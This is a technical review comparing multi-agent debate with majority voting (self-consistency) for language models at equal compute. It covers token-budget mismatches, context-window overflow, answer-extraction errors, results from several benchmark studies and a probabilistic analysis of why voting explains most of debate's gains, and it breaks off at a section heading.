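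The comparison with debate and Reflexion allowed at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency took 20 samples, debate used six agents and three passes for a total of 18 responses, and Reflexion had up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. Self-consistency did best on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it performed about as well as the others. The curves for debate and self-consistency coincide for the first six queries, because six agents answering independently are the same as six samples. After that, accuracy rose more slowly for debate than for self-consistency, and the difference was larger when compute was measured in tokens instead of queries. Reflexion consistently did worst. In a separate test with GPT-4 it clearly overtook self-consistency, but only when an oracle told it which answers were correct.

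There were exceptions. On HotpotQA, Plan and Solve combined with voting beat ordinary self-consistency, although the combined method is also a vote, with a different prompt. Tree of Thoughts did much better than voting on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. With GPT-4, its top-ranked answer was correct for 74 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 17 per cent for a vote over 100 samples. More samples would hardly have helped, because the vote's accuracy had already levelled off.

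The study concludes that self-consistency beats Tree of Thoughts on this puzzle with GPT-3.5, but the appendix shows that this depends on the scoring. If any correct attempt counts, the 100 samples solved 46 per cent of the puzzles and the tree search solved 35 per cent. If only the top-ranked answer counts, the samples solved 4 per cent and the tree search 25 per cent. Counting any correct attempt is defensible here, since a program can check whether an expression equals 24, but it does not test voting.

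With only 100 questions per dataset, differences of a few points mean little. The pattern across datasets and models is more convincing, and later work has mostly confirmed it. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate tied with the vote or lost to it even when the tokens read were not counted. Tran and Kiela reached a similar conclusion when they compared single agents with teams using the same number of thinking tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues reported contrary results. The study's preference for matching total tokens has less support, since Yang and Shi, Tran and Kiela, and Ferreira and colleagues all matched their systems on something else. Plotting the whole curve, as the study does, avoids some of this disagreement because a reader who prefers another budget can look further along the axis.

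### Limits that don't produce equal use

Two systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens but did not require the models to reach the cap. With a cap of 10,000, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B averaged 1,307 thinking tokens per question as a single agent on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It averaged 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in an ensemble, where several agents answer independently and a judge chooses. A single agent stops when it has an answer, while each call in a team completes its own reasoning. Tighter caps gave a closer match. With a cap of 1,000, the single agent used 800 tokens and the debate used 1,000.

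The mismatch does not undermine the conclusion here, because the single agent scored slightly higher than the debate with about a third of the compute. Had the debate scored higher, the shared cap of 10,000 would not have shown that it did so at equal compute.

Tran and Kiela could not establish how much thinking Gemini 2.5 did. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, not a strict limit. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that combine facts, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent averaged 1,687 thinking tokens with a requested budget of 10,000. The thinking text it returned had only 251 words, which Tran and Kiela convert to about 359 tokens, so the reported count was 4.7 times the visible one. Raising the requested budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the reported count from 637 to 1,687, but the visible text barely changed, from 354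 to 359 tokens.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on which of these counts is used. Tran and Kiela also tested a team of agents that work through a question one after another in planned steps. At the 10,000-token setting, the team's reported count was 1,681 thinking tokens, practically the same as the single agent's, but its visible thinking came to about 977 tokens, 2.7 times the single agent's. Tran and Kiela describe the reported counts as inflated and suggest that they may include reasoning that never appears in the text. But if the visible text is only a condensed version of the reasoning, the reported count may be the accurate one. Tran and Kiela matched the systems on the requested budget because it was the only quantity they could control, which makes the comparison reproducible but doesn't establish that the compute was equal.

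It helps to check the count against the provider's bill. Yang and Shi did this before setting any budgets, and their recorded costs came within 1 per cent of what Google and OpenAI charged. Hidden reasoning made up 82 per cent of the Gemini agent's output in that run, so counting only the visible text would have missed most of the output. But the service that hosted another model, Qwen3.5-9B, applied the token limit only to visible text. As a result, ten calls each produced about 131,000 reasoning tokens and used up the budget for a whole conversation.

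Token limits can also put the vote at a disadvantage. Ferreira and colleagues gave reasoning models a budget of 40,960 thinking tokens, but their software identified these models by name and failed to recognise eight of them, which ran with the default limit of 4,096. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, many of these models' independent samples ran out of tokens mid-derivation, and for one model as few as 60 per cent contained a readable answer. The limit affected debate less, because in later passes agents could start from an answer that another agent had already reached. Across all 23 models, debate led the vote by 3.2 points, a lead that was not statistically significant. Once the full budget was restored, debate was 0.6 points behind.

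Similar problems may remain in some of their other scores. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B scored 72 per cent as a single agent but 61 per cent with a vote over nine samples. A vote does worse than a single response on questions where the most common answer is wrong, but an overall drop of 11 points is surprising. Truncated samples could explain the drop, especially because the single agent was told to double-check its answer, which gave it more chances to finish.

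### Overflowing transcripts and misread answers

In a debate, unlike in independent sampling, the prompt grows with every pass and can outgrow the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the prompt and response can contain together. In the example with 300-token responses, an agent reads 2,000 tokens in the third pass. If the responses were 10,000 tokens long, as they can be when agents pass on their full reasoning, it would read 60,200 tokens, more than many servers are set up to accept.

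Ferreira and colleagues had this problem with five models that reason at length, which they initially served with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the transcript filled the window, the model had no room to respond and returned an empty answer without an error message. The scoring program counted the empty answer as wrong. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, between 93 and 100 per cent of the final responses were empty on three of the tasks.

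The server settings caused almost all of debate's apparent disadvantage. In the first run, debate was 1.84 points behind a vote with the same number of responses and the same temperatures. Leaving out the affected results reduced the deficit to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06. Anyone who reports that debate lowers accuracy should therefore check for empty final responses, particularly with reasoning models.

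A larger context window only postpones the problem. With three agents, each with the full thinking budget, prompts in the third pass of the GPQA debates reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, and the software had to shorten the responses to fit. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Llama 2 had a window of about 4,000 tokens, so its debates also hit the limit and had to stop at a smaller budget than the vote. A plot against budget then shows a shorter curve for debate, which is less misleading than scoring the missing answers as wrong.

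The program that extracts the answers can introduce another error. Debaters often quote other agents' answers before giving their own, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may record one that the agent quoted only to reject it. For example, if an agent writes "Agent 2's answer of B is wrong, and the correct answer is C," the program would record B. This lowers debate's score when agents correct one another's mistakes and raises it when they reject correct answers. Independent samples contain no quotes from other agents, so the error almost entirely affects the debate results.

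Ferreira and colleagues avoided this on multiple-choice questions by taking the last answer explicitly stated in each response. When none of the agents gave a readable answer, they marked the question wrong. Leaving such questions out would have favoured whichever method failed more often on hard ones. In Wunderlich and colleagues' approach, the program adds a prompt for the final choice and selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This always produces an answer and doesn't depend on finding a letter in a long discussion.

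### Compute spent on finding the design

Counts of tokens per question leave out the tokens used to choose the system. A researcher may try many role prompts and different numbers of agents and passes, or let a program search for a good arrangement, and then report only the tokens the chosen system uses when it runs. If the search used S tokens and the system later answers Q questions, the search adds S/Q tokens to each question, so whether the omission matters depends mostly on Q.

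Wunderlich and colleagues processed 1.56 billion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model in their experiments, which gives an idea of the scale, although they were studying many methods and not searching for one product. Spread over 1,000 questions, those tokens would add 1.56 million to each, far more than the 12,600 used by the example debate, but over 100 million questions they would add about 16. A company that will run the same system for years can reasonably ignore this extra compute, but someone tuning a team for one small dataset can't.

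Trying more settings also tends to raise a method's best score, because the best of many settings on a given set of questions is partly the luckiest. Wunderlich and colleagues varied two settings for debate (agents and passes) and two for the mixture-of-agents (models and layers), but only the number of samples for self-consistency. The multi-agent methods' advantages of 1.3 and 2.7 points compare the best result of each method, so these methods had more chances to produce a high score. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another would remove the benefit of those extra chances.

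## Does debate beat self-consistency at equal compute?

Debate usually doesn't beat self-consistency at equal compute. In four studies from 2023 to 2026, researchers compared debates among copies of one model with votes over independent responses. At similar numbers of responses, the vote tied or won most of the comparisons. Debate won the rest, a few by wide margins, and those wins depended heavily on the prompts, the model and the question set.

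### Nine responses on grade-school maths

Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' original debate experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using the same prompts and three GPT-3.5 agents, and gave self-consistency the same number of responses. Two passes of debate used six responses and scored 83.2 per cent, while self-consistency scored 85.3 per cent with six, a lead of 2.1 percentage points, or about 28 problems. A third pass brought debate to nine responses and 83.0 per cent, while self-consistency scored 88.2 per cent with nine, a lead of 5.2 points, or about 69 problems.

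A vote over three independent responses scored 82.5 per cent. A three-agent debate also starts with three independent responses, so a vote taken at that point should score about the same. The first exchange between the agents then added less than a point and the second added nothing, whereas three more independent responses raised the vote's accuracy by 2.8 points and another three raised it by a further 2.9.

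Huang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of responses but did not count the text that the debaters had to read, and this omission favours debate. Matching on generated tokens instead might help debate a little more. According to the counts in Du and colleagues' conference paper, a six-response vote generates about a quarter more text than a six-response debate, so a vote limited to the same amount of text would have about five responses. The vote scored 82.5 with three responses and 85.3 with six, so with five it would probably still be slightly ahead of debate.

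A margin of 5.2 points on 1,319 problems is too large to attribute to the choice of problems. But the result comes from one early-2023 model on one dataset and is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that the original debate's advantage could disappear once the vote used as many responses as the debate.

### How much the prompt matters

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested the original debate, Multi-Persona and ChatEval on a wider range of questions, again mostly with GPT-3.5. Three of its seven question sets were medical: MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), PubMedQA (biomedical research) and the clinical topics in MMLU. The others covered everyday reading comprehension (CosmosQA), difficult science questions (GPQA), the positions of chess pieces, and 50 of the trick arithmetic questions that Liang and colleagues compiled.

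Smit and colleagues ran each method in several configurations and plotted accuracy against cost in dollars, rather than fixing a budget. The costs in their appendix work out to almost exactly 0.3 cents per response for both the original debate and the vote when neither prompt included worked examples. Debaters read longer prompts, but this hardly affected the reported cost, so comparing these runs at equal dollars is practically the same as comparing them at equal numbers of responses.

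Two of the configurations in the appendix are fairly closely matched. One is a debate among three agents with two passes, which produces six responses, and the other is a vote that cost five times as much as a single response, which implies five samples. Both used step-by-step prompts without worked examples. The appendix's headings for MedQA and MMLU appear to be swapped, since the costs under each fit the size of the other dataset. The table below corrects for this.

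| Question set | Questions | Vote, 5 responses | Debate, 6 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 59 | 63 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 74 | 73 |
| MMLU, clinical topics | 123 | 64 | 70 |
| CosmosQA | 500 | 46 | 35 |
| Trick arithmetic | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| GPQA | 448 | 25 | 26 |

Debate and self-consistency each scored higher on three sets. Only the differences on MedQA and CosmosQA are large for the number of questions. The 6-point difference on the trick questions, by contrast, comes from three questions. Debate scored higher on MedQA and much lower on CosmosQA, so a paper that tested on only one of them could have reported a gain or a large loss for debate, depending on which it used.

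The prompt often mattered more than the choice between debating and voting. On the clinical MMLU questions, voting scored between 64 and 78 per cent with four different prompts. The original debate method scored at most 73 across the twelve configurations that Smit and colleagues tried. On MedQA, its best score was 64, one point above the 63 that their appendix lists for voting with worked examples in the prompt. Their summary table makes the gap look larger because it gives voting's best score as 60. Medprompt, which also involves no debate, scored 65 by sampling several responses with worked examples and a shuffled order of answer options.

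Debate's best scores showed their clearest advantage on the chess questions, where Multi-Persona reached 33 per cent and ChatEval 32, compared with 27 for self-consistency. But a best score depends partly on luck, and debate had more configurations to try. Smit and colleagues therefore ran a better test on the medical sets and three of the others, choosing for each set the configuration that had done best on the other two sets in its group. On the medical questions, self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest, although the original debate and ChatEval still beat a single agent. In the other group, only self-consistency and Multi-Persona beat a single agent.

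### Tuning the level of agreement

Smit and colleagues suspected that debate was harder to set up well rather than inherently worse. Multi-Persona was a good test case because its second agent is told to disagree with the first, even when the first is right. On average, Multi-Persona's final answers were less accurate than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100.

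On 376 MedQA questions, this improved Multi-Persona's performance by about 15 per cent and the original debate's by about 5 per cent, but barely changed ChatEval's. The paper does not say whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. With the setting at 90 per cent, Multi-Persona went from the worst method to the best on the full MedQA set, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt.

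This result favours debate, and extra compute probably doesn't explain it. Before tuning, Multi-Persona cost about $12 to $13 on MedQA, compared with $19 for the five-response vote. But Smit and colleagues chose the setting on questions from MedQA and then reported the result on all of MedQA, so the tuning and test questions overlap. They also put less effort into tuning the vote, whose accuracy varied a great deal with its prompt.

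The best setting did not carry over reliably between tasks or models either. On the trick arithmetic questions, Multi-Persona did better when the second agent disagreed more, presumably because the obvious answer is usually wrong. The 90 per cent setting worked for GPT-4 on MedQA but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model. Without a set of similar questions with known answers to tune the debate on, there is no good way to know in advance whether the agents should mostly agree or mostly argue.

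It is also unclear how much the agents still debate at 90 per cent agreement. The arrangement is closer to one agent answering, a second usually confirming, and a judge choosing between them when they differ. Part of the improvement must come from removing a harmful instruction.

### Five methods on nine benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues reran the five early methods as published, without tuning them to each dataset, at about six calls per question. They used four models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. None of the five methods beat a plain chain of thought in more than 20 per cent (seven) of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, even though a chain of thought takes only one call.

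Self-consistency was a harder baseline to beat. The ICLR Blogposts version of the study reports GPT-4o-mini results for five debate methods on seven benchmarks where self-consistency applies. Debate scored higher than self-consistency in three of the 35 comparisons. On MATH, the original debate method scored 75.4 per cent and Exchange-of-Thought 75.9, against 74.0 for self-consistency. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from admission and qualification exams, ChatEval scored 68.9 and self-consistency 67.1.

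These leads are small. Zhang and colleagues used at most 500 questions per benchmark, and a score of 75 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The two wins on MATH may still reflect something about competition mathematics, since two different methods produced them. But Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse all did worse than the vote on the same questions, by 5 to 22 points.

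Debate seemed to do better with the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. In the blog version, it won six of 35 comparisons, one of them by a wide margin, with ChatEval scoring 57.9 on AGIEval against the vote's 42.5. A single chain of thought also beat the vote there, with 46.7, so something may have gone wrong with the vote. On MATH, the blog reports 30.0 per cent for the vote, below both the original debate (40.2) and ChatEval (39.8), but the paper reports 42.3, above both. With the paper's figure, debate wins four comparisons instead of six, three of them on AGIEval.

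The two versions also differ on whether Exchange-of-Thought beats a chain of thought on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini. The blog reports 94.4 per cent for Exchange-of-Thought and 93.6 for the chain of thought, and describes this as consistent with the original paper. Zhang and colleagues' paper reports 91.4 for Exchange-of-Thought, which puts it below the chain of thought. Both Exchange-of-Thought scores are lower than the vote's 95.7, so the discrepancy doesn't affect that comparison.

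Some of debate's losses reflect brittle software more than the method itself. With the small Llama model, AgentVerse scored 5.5 per cent on GSM8K, while a single bare prompt scored 70.4 per cent. AgentVerse requires agents to answer in a strict format, and the debate fails if one of them departs from it. This matters to anyone who wants to run AgentVerse on a small model, but it is weak evidence about whether exchanging answers helps.

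Zhang and colleagues tested whether the debates had been too small. They added agents and passes and increased the vote's budget to match, but accuracy did not reliably improve. When they plotted accuracy against tokens, Exchange-of-Thought improved with more tokens on GSM8K and MMLU, as did the original debate method on HumanEval, but other methods still scored higher on those benchmarks. They did not search for better prompts, and Smit and colleagues found that prompts can change the ranking. The study is therefore strong evidence against using the published methods as they are, but weaker evidence against debate in general.

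The question also remains open for programming. Zhang and colleagues did not run self-consistency on HumanEval or MBPP, where a simple count is not enough to determine whether two programs agree. AgentVerse beat a chain of thought on HumanEval, but there is therefore no compute-matched vote to compare it with. A possible baseline would run several independently written programs on the same inputs and choose one from the largest group with identical outputs.

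### Twenty-three open-weight models

Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest of the four comparisons, using 23 open-weight models from eleven vendors, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. For each model, they compared a three-pass debate among three copies with a vote over nine samples. They tested both methods on the same 100 problems per task with the same spread of temperatures, so neither benefited from more varied sampling.

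The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models, corrected for full context windows and, on GPQA Diamond, for the thinking limits. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with altered wording and numbers, so memorised answers are less useful.

| Task | Single agent | Debate, 9 responses | Vote, 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 88.8 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
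| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate beat the single agent by about 3 to 7 points wherever the single agent had room to improve, and the vote beat it by about as much. Among the four main tasks, debate and the vote were statistically indistinguishable on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The 0.06-point deficit that remained after the context-window correction is an average over teams of three, five and seven agents, so larger teams do not seem to change the result.

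CommonsenseQA is the only task where the vote has a clear lead. The vote scored higher than debate with 16 of the 23 models, lower with three, and the same with four. Self-consistency also scored higher on this benchmark in *HCP-MAD* (2026), by 85.2 to 84.9 per cent, although the paper's mixed-model debate did better on average over six benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the questions are simple and leave little to refine, so debate adds noise.

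Unusual results from a few models affect the averages. In arithmetic, debate's lead of 0.9 points comes entirely from Phi-4-mini, which scored 96 per cent in debate and as a single agent but only 67 with a vote. Without that model, the vote would lead by 0.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, all three Qwen3.5 models scored 8 to 11 points lower with a vote than as single agents, possibly because some samples ran out of tokens. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, did even worse in debate, scoring 53 per cent against 78 as a single agent. Excluding all three raises the vote's lead from 2.0 points to 2.8. If anything, then, these unusual results seem to hide a small advantage for the vote.

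The gains over a single agent are less reliable than the comparison between debate and the vote. The single agent was told to double-check its answer, which may have lowered its score, as reviewing did for the models that Huang and colleagues tested. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 17 per cent as a single agent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. It scored 49 in debate and 45 with the vote. This model accounts for 1.4 of the 3.3 points that debate gained on GSM8K, and for 1.4 of the 6.6 points on MMLU.

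### What extra passes add

Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of passes from one to five. They used ten teams of three different models, so the figures may not apply exactly to copies of one model. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent after the first, independent pass to 87.2 after the second, then stayed almost flat at 87.4, 87.5 and 87.0 after the third, fourth and fifth. On CommonsenseQA it peaked at 81.0 after two passes and fell to 78.6 after five, slightly below its level after the first pass.

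Huang and colleagues' debates had also stopped improving after the first exchange. The weakest of the ten teams gained the most from that exchange, rising from 61.5 to 74.2 per cent, but lost some of the gain in later passes. Because each pass adds three responses, these figures do not compare debate with a vote at equal compute. They do show that a third pass is hardly worth the extra compute, since it requires 50 per cent more responses and longer prompts for a gain of about 0.2 points.

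### Biographies

Du and colleagues reported a gain on biographies without a voting baseline, and Ferreira and colleagues built one from independent samples. A program split each biography into separate claims, and three language models that took no part in the debates checked each claim against a reference article. The score is the number of claims the article supports divided by the number it either supports or contradicts.

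Single agents scored 54.6 per cent, debates 55.6 per cent, and claims from nine independent biographies 64.6 per cent. Of the 23 models, 21 did better with independent biographies than with debate, and ten did worse with debate than with a single agent. These results show little sign of the benefit to factual accuracy that made this task a showcase for debate.

The 9-point lead for independent writing is harder to interpret. The program pooled the claims from all nine biographies before calculating the score, while for debate it pooled the claims from the three final biographies. Pooling would not raise the score if every draft were equally accurate, but one bad draft lowers the score less among nine than among three. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that pooling explains part of the lead over a single agent, and consider the comparison with debate more robust. Turning the nine drafts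 into one finished biography would also take another call.

The score also doesn't account for how much a model writes. The smallest model from one vendor scored highest among single agents partly because it declined to write about people it had no information on. The judging models also differed, with Google's giving higher scores than the two from OpenAI. These problems affect all the methods, so they cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the ranking.

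### How far the results apply in late 2026

The main comparisons in all four studies used copies of one model, and nearly all of them used questions with short answers that a program can count or check. The debates also had similar designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that agents usually read all the others' responses word for word and a vote decides the result, and it attributes this design to convention rather than systematic comparison. The negative results apply most directly to this common design, and people working on better versions seem to accept them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, starts by observing that plain debate often does worse than a majority vote, then proposes improvements.

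Short answers give voting an advantage because counting them takes almost no compute, whereas combining plans, reports or long pieces of code takes an extra step that can fail. The biography results suggest that independent drafts are a good starting point for longer outputs too, but one task with automated judges is weak evidence. The tests were also almost entirely on text. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise debate research for being largely restricted to a single modality and for using inconsistent settings.

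The age and size of the models are a more serious limit. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 were all far behind the best models by late 2026, and Ferreira and colleagues deliberately chose small ones. They argue that the most capable models would score so close to 100 per cent on these benchmarks that debate would have nothing left to improve. That is a good reason not to test the most capable models on GSM8K, but it does not apply to problems those models still get wrong.

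Stronger models could favour either method. They may be better at recognising a good argument, which would help debate, and in AgentVerse only the GPT-3.5 agents gave up correct answers after bad feedback. But stronger models also produce better independent samples, and the available data shows no obvious trend towards debate. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in Ferreira and colleagues' pool, debate scored within one point of self-consistency on arithmetic, GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. This is only one model, and its scores on three of those tasks left little room for improvement.

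Some recent papers report that modified debates beat matched votes. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), three agents debated for three passes, with a memory of earlier experience and weights for the agents' confidence. This debate had higher average accuracy than a nine-response vote on all three models tested. Nine was the largest of the three vote sizes tried, and the vote's accuracy was still rising with the number of responses. The debate and the vote used equal numbers of responses, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the exchange between agents and how much from the memory.

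*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) tests debates among Grok, GPT and Mistral agents, which are closer to current commercial systems. Its baselines are also stricter than most, because the votes used more than nine samples to make up for the compute that debaters spend on communication. One debate method, which prunes the discussion as it proceeds, beat every vote on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, no other debate method in the main experiments beat the vote that sampled from all three models. Because the teams mix models, these results don't show whether copies of a single frontier model would benefit from debate. A direct test would use problems that the model often gets wrong, give voting and debate the same total compute, and tune the prompts for both methods on separate questions.

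## Why does voting explain most of debate's gain?

Agents in a debate first answer independently, and a majority vote over those few answers is usually more accurate than a single response. The discussion that follows can raise accuracy further only if it corrects wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones. In most experiments, this further gain is small or zero.

### The arithmetic of voting

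Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each response is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority vote over three responses is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6, this is 64.8 per cent, and a vote over nine responses raises it to 73.3 per cent. When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. At p = 0.4, three responses give 35.2 per cent and nine give 26.7 per cent.

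The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for voters who are equally accurate, right more often than wrong, independent of one another, and choosing between exactly two options. If the number of voters is kept odd, the majority's accuracy rises with each increase in that number and approaches 100 per cent.

Each additional pair of votes adds less than the one before, because two extra votes can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the two sides, and that becomes less likely as votes are added. At p = 0.6, going from one response to three adds 4.8 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 2.3. At p = 0.9, three responses already give 97.2 per cent, so more votes or an exchange can add less than 3 points.

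When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. This helps on maths problems with numerical answers, where wrong responses tend to scatter over many numbers.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if the model's most probable answer is right, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. Voting over enough responses gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. On one hard question, a claim from the fact-checking dataset AVERITEC, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict in 34 per cent of responses and the same wrong verdict in 56 per cent. A single response to this claim is therefore right about a third of the time, while a vote over many responses is almost never right.

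On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise with a few votes and fall with many. The table gives the exact accuracy for questions with two possible answers.

| Accuracy of a single response | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 100 |
| 40% on every question | 40.0 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
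| 85% on six questions in ten, 40% on the rest | 67.0 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 60.0 |

After five votes, accuracy on the easy questions in the mixed set is close to its ceiling, while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of calls gives 5.2 here. Their theorem on when accuracy rises and falls has some of its conditions swapped in print, but their simulations agree with this calculation. On AVERITEC, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000, even when the model first discarded the answers it judged wrong.

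In a compute-matched comparison, the largest vote the budget allows is not always the strongest baseline. In the mixed set, a debate that scored 70.8 per cent with nine responses would beat the nine-response vote but lose to the five-response vote.

The mixed set also shows how samples from one model can have correlated errors. The samples are independent on any given question, but a wrong response suggests that the question is hard and that the next response is likely to be wrong too. *Odds Law* (2026) converts a correlation γ between votes into an effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), which cannot exceed 1/γ. If γ is 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the mixed set γ is 0.22, so nine votes are equivalent to 3.3.

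This number is only a rough guide to accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a normal approximation, which gives 74.3 per cent for nine votes on the mixed set, 4 points above the exact figure. The approximation treats all questions alike, so it doesn't account for those that voting can never get right. *Odds Law* also shows that, with unlimited votes, the error rate exactly equals the share of questions on which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which is 40 per cent here.

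Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that language models often make errors on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges had only two effective votes. By the formula above, this happens when the correlation is about 0.44.

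### Five agents with and without exchange

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's gain exists before the agents exchange any answers. They ran five copies of a small open-weight model on seven benchmarks, took a majority vote over the independent first answers, and compared it with votes taken after two, three or five exchanges. In one version, every agent read all the others' responses, in another each read only some, and in a third a central agent merged the responses.

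With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent over the seven benchmarks, the vote 76.9, and the best version of debate 73.8. With Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9. Debate scored lower than the vote even though a debate with two exchanges used fifteen responses and the vote used five. Further exchanges didn't help. When every Qwen agent read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8 per cent after two exchanges to 71.1 after three and 70.5 after five.

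The table breaks down the Qwen results for that version of debate. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF it picks the more helpful or less harmful of two replies.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Average agent after one exchange | Vote before any exchange | Vote after two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
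| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

The vote's lead comes entirely from the two maths benchmarks. Without arithmetic, which has only 100 questions, the vote averages 73.2 per cent and debate 73.4. Debate tied or led on the five multiple-choice benchmarks, though its largest lead, on CommonsenseQA, is 8 questions out of 300. With Llama, the vote's lead is spread more widely, and it beat the best version of debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

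If each Qwen agent had an independent 81.5 per cent chance of answering each CommonsenseQA question correctly, a vote over five agents would score at least 95 per cent, but the actual vote scored 83.0. The agents evidently miss mostly the same questions, which leaves little for a vote to correct. On HH-RLHF they do no better than guessing, so a vote has no edge over chance to amplify.

Smaller tests with stronger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3 per cent on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the best debate were within about a point on all four benchmarks.

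### A model that counts answers

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its "belief" in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with its weights as parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of giving an answer equals the agent's belief in it. After an exchange, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each response that gave that answer, including its own.

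Let W be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer, and m the number of responses it reads. If the agents are copies of one model and all read one another, they all have the same belief, so on average mp of the m responses are right. The expected new belief is

(Wp + mp) / (W + m) = p

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate can move the agents towards or away from the right answer, but on average debate does neither.

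A three-agent example shows the effect on the vote. Each agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so p is 0.6. The agents first answer independently, and then each adds the same three responses to its weights.

| Right answers in the first pass | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Accuracy of the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.750 | 84.4% |
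| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 | 31.6% |
| Average | | 0.600 | 64.2% |

The average belief is unchanged, but the vote has become slightly less accurate, down from 64.8 per cent before the exchange. The agents have now all been influenced by the same first-round answers, so their errors are correlated and the second vote improves accuracy less. The debate has used six responses by this point, and a vote over six independent responses, with ties broken at random, would have been 68.3 per cent accurate. On a hard question, with the two weights reversed, voting lowers accuracy, and the exchange weakens that effect too, raising the vote's accuracy from 35.2 to 35.8 per cent.

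When three agents simply adopt the majority answer, their accuracy isn't a martingale. After one exchange, all three give the answer that won the first vote. Their average accuracy rises from 60 to 64.8 per cent, but the group's answer stays the same. Better individual answers after debate therefore don't show that the group's answer improved.

Debate could also improve the group's vote without changing the agents' average accuracy. If three agents are right 60 per cent of the time on average, their majority vote can be right on 40 to 90 per cent of questions, depending on how the right answers are spread. It reaches 90 per cent if exactly two agents are right on nine questions in ten. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also points out that debate may affect the correlation between agents without changing expected correctness. Choi and colleagues'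 conclusion that voting does "essentially all the work" therefore depends on the details of their model as well as on the martingale.

### Where the model falls short

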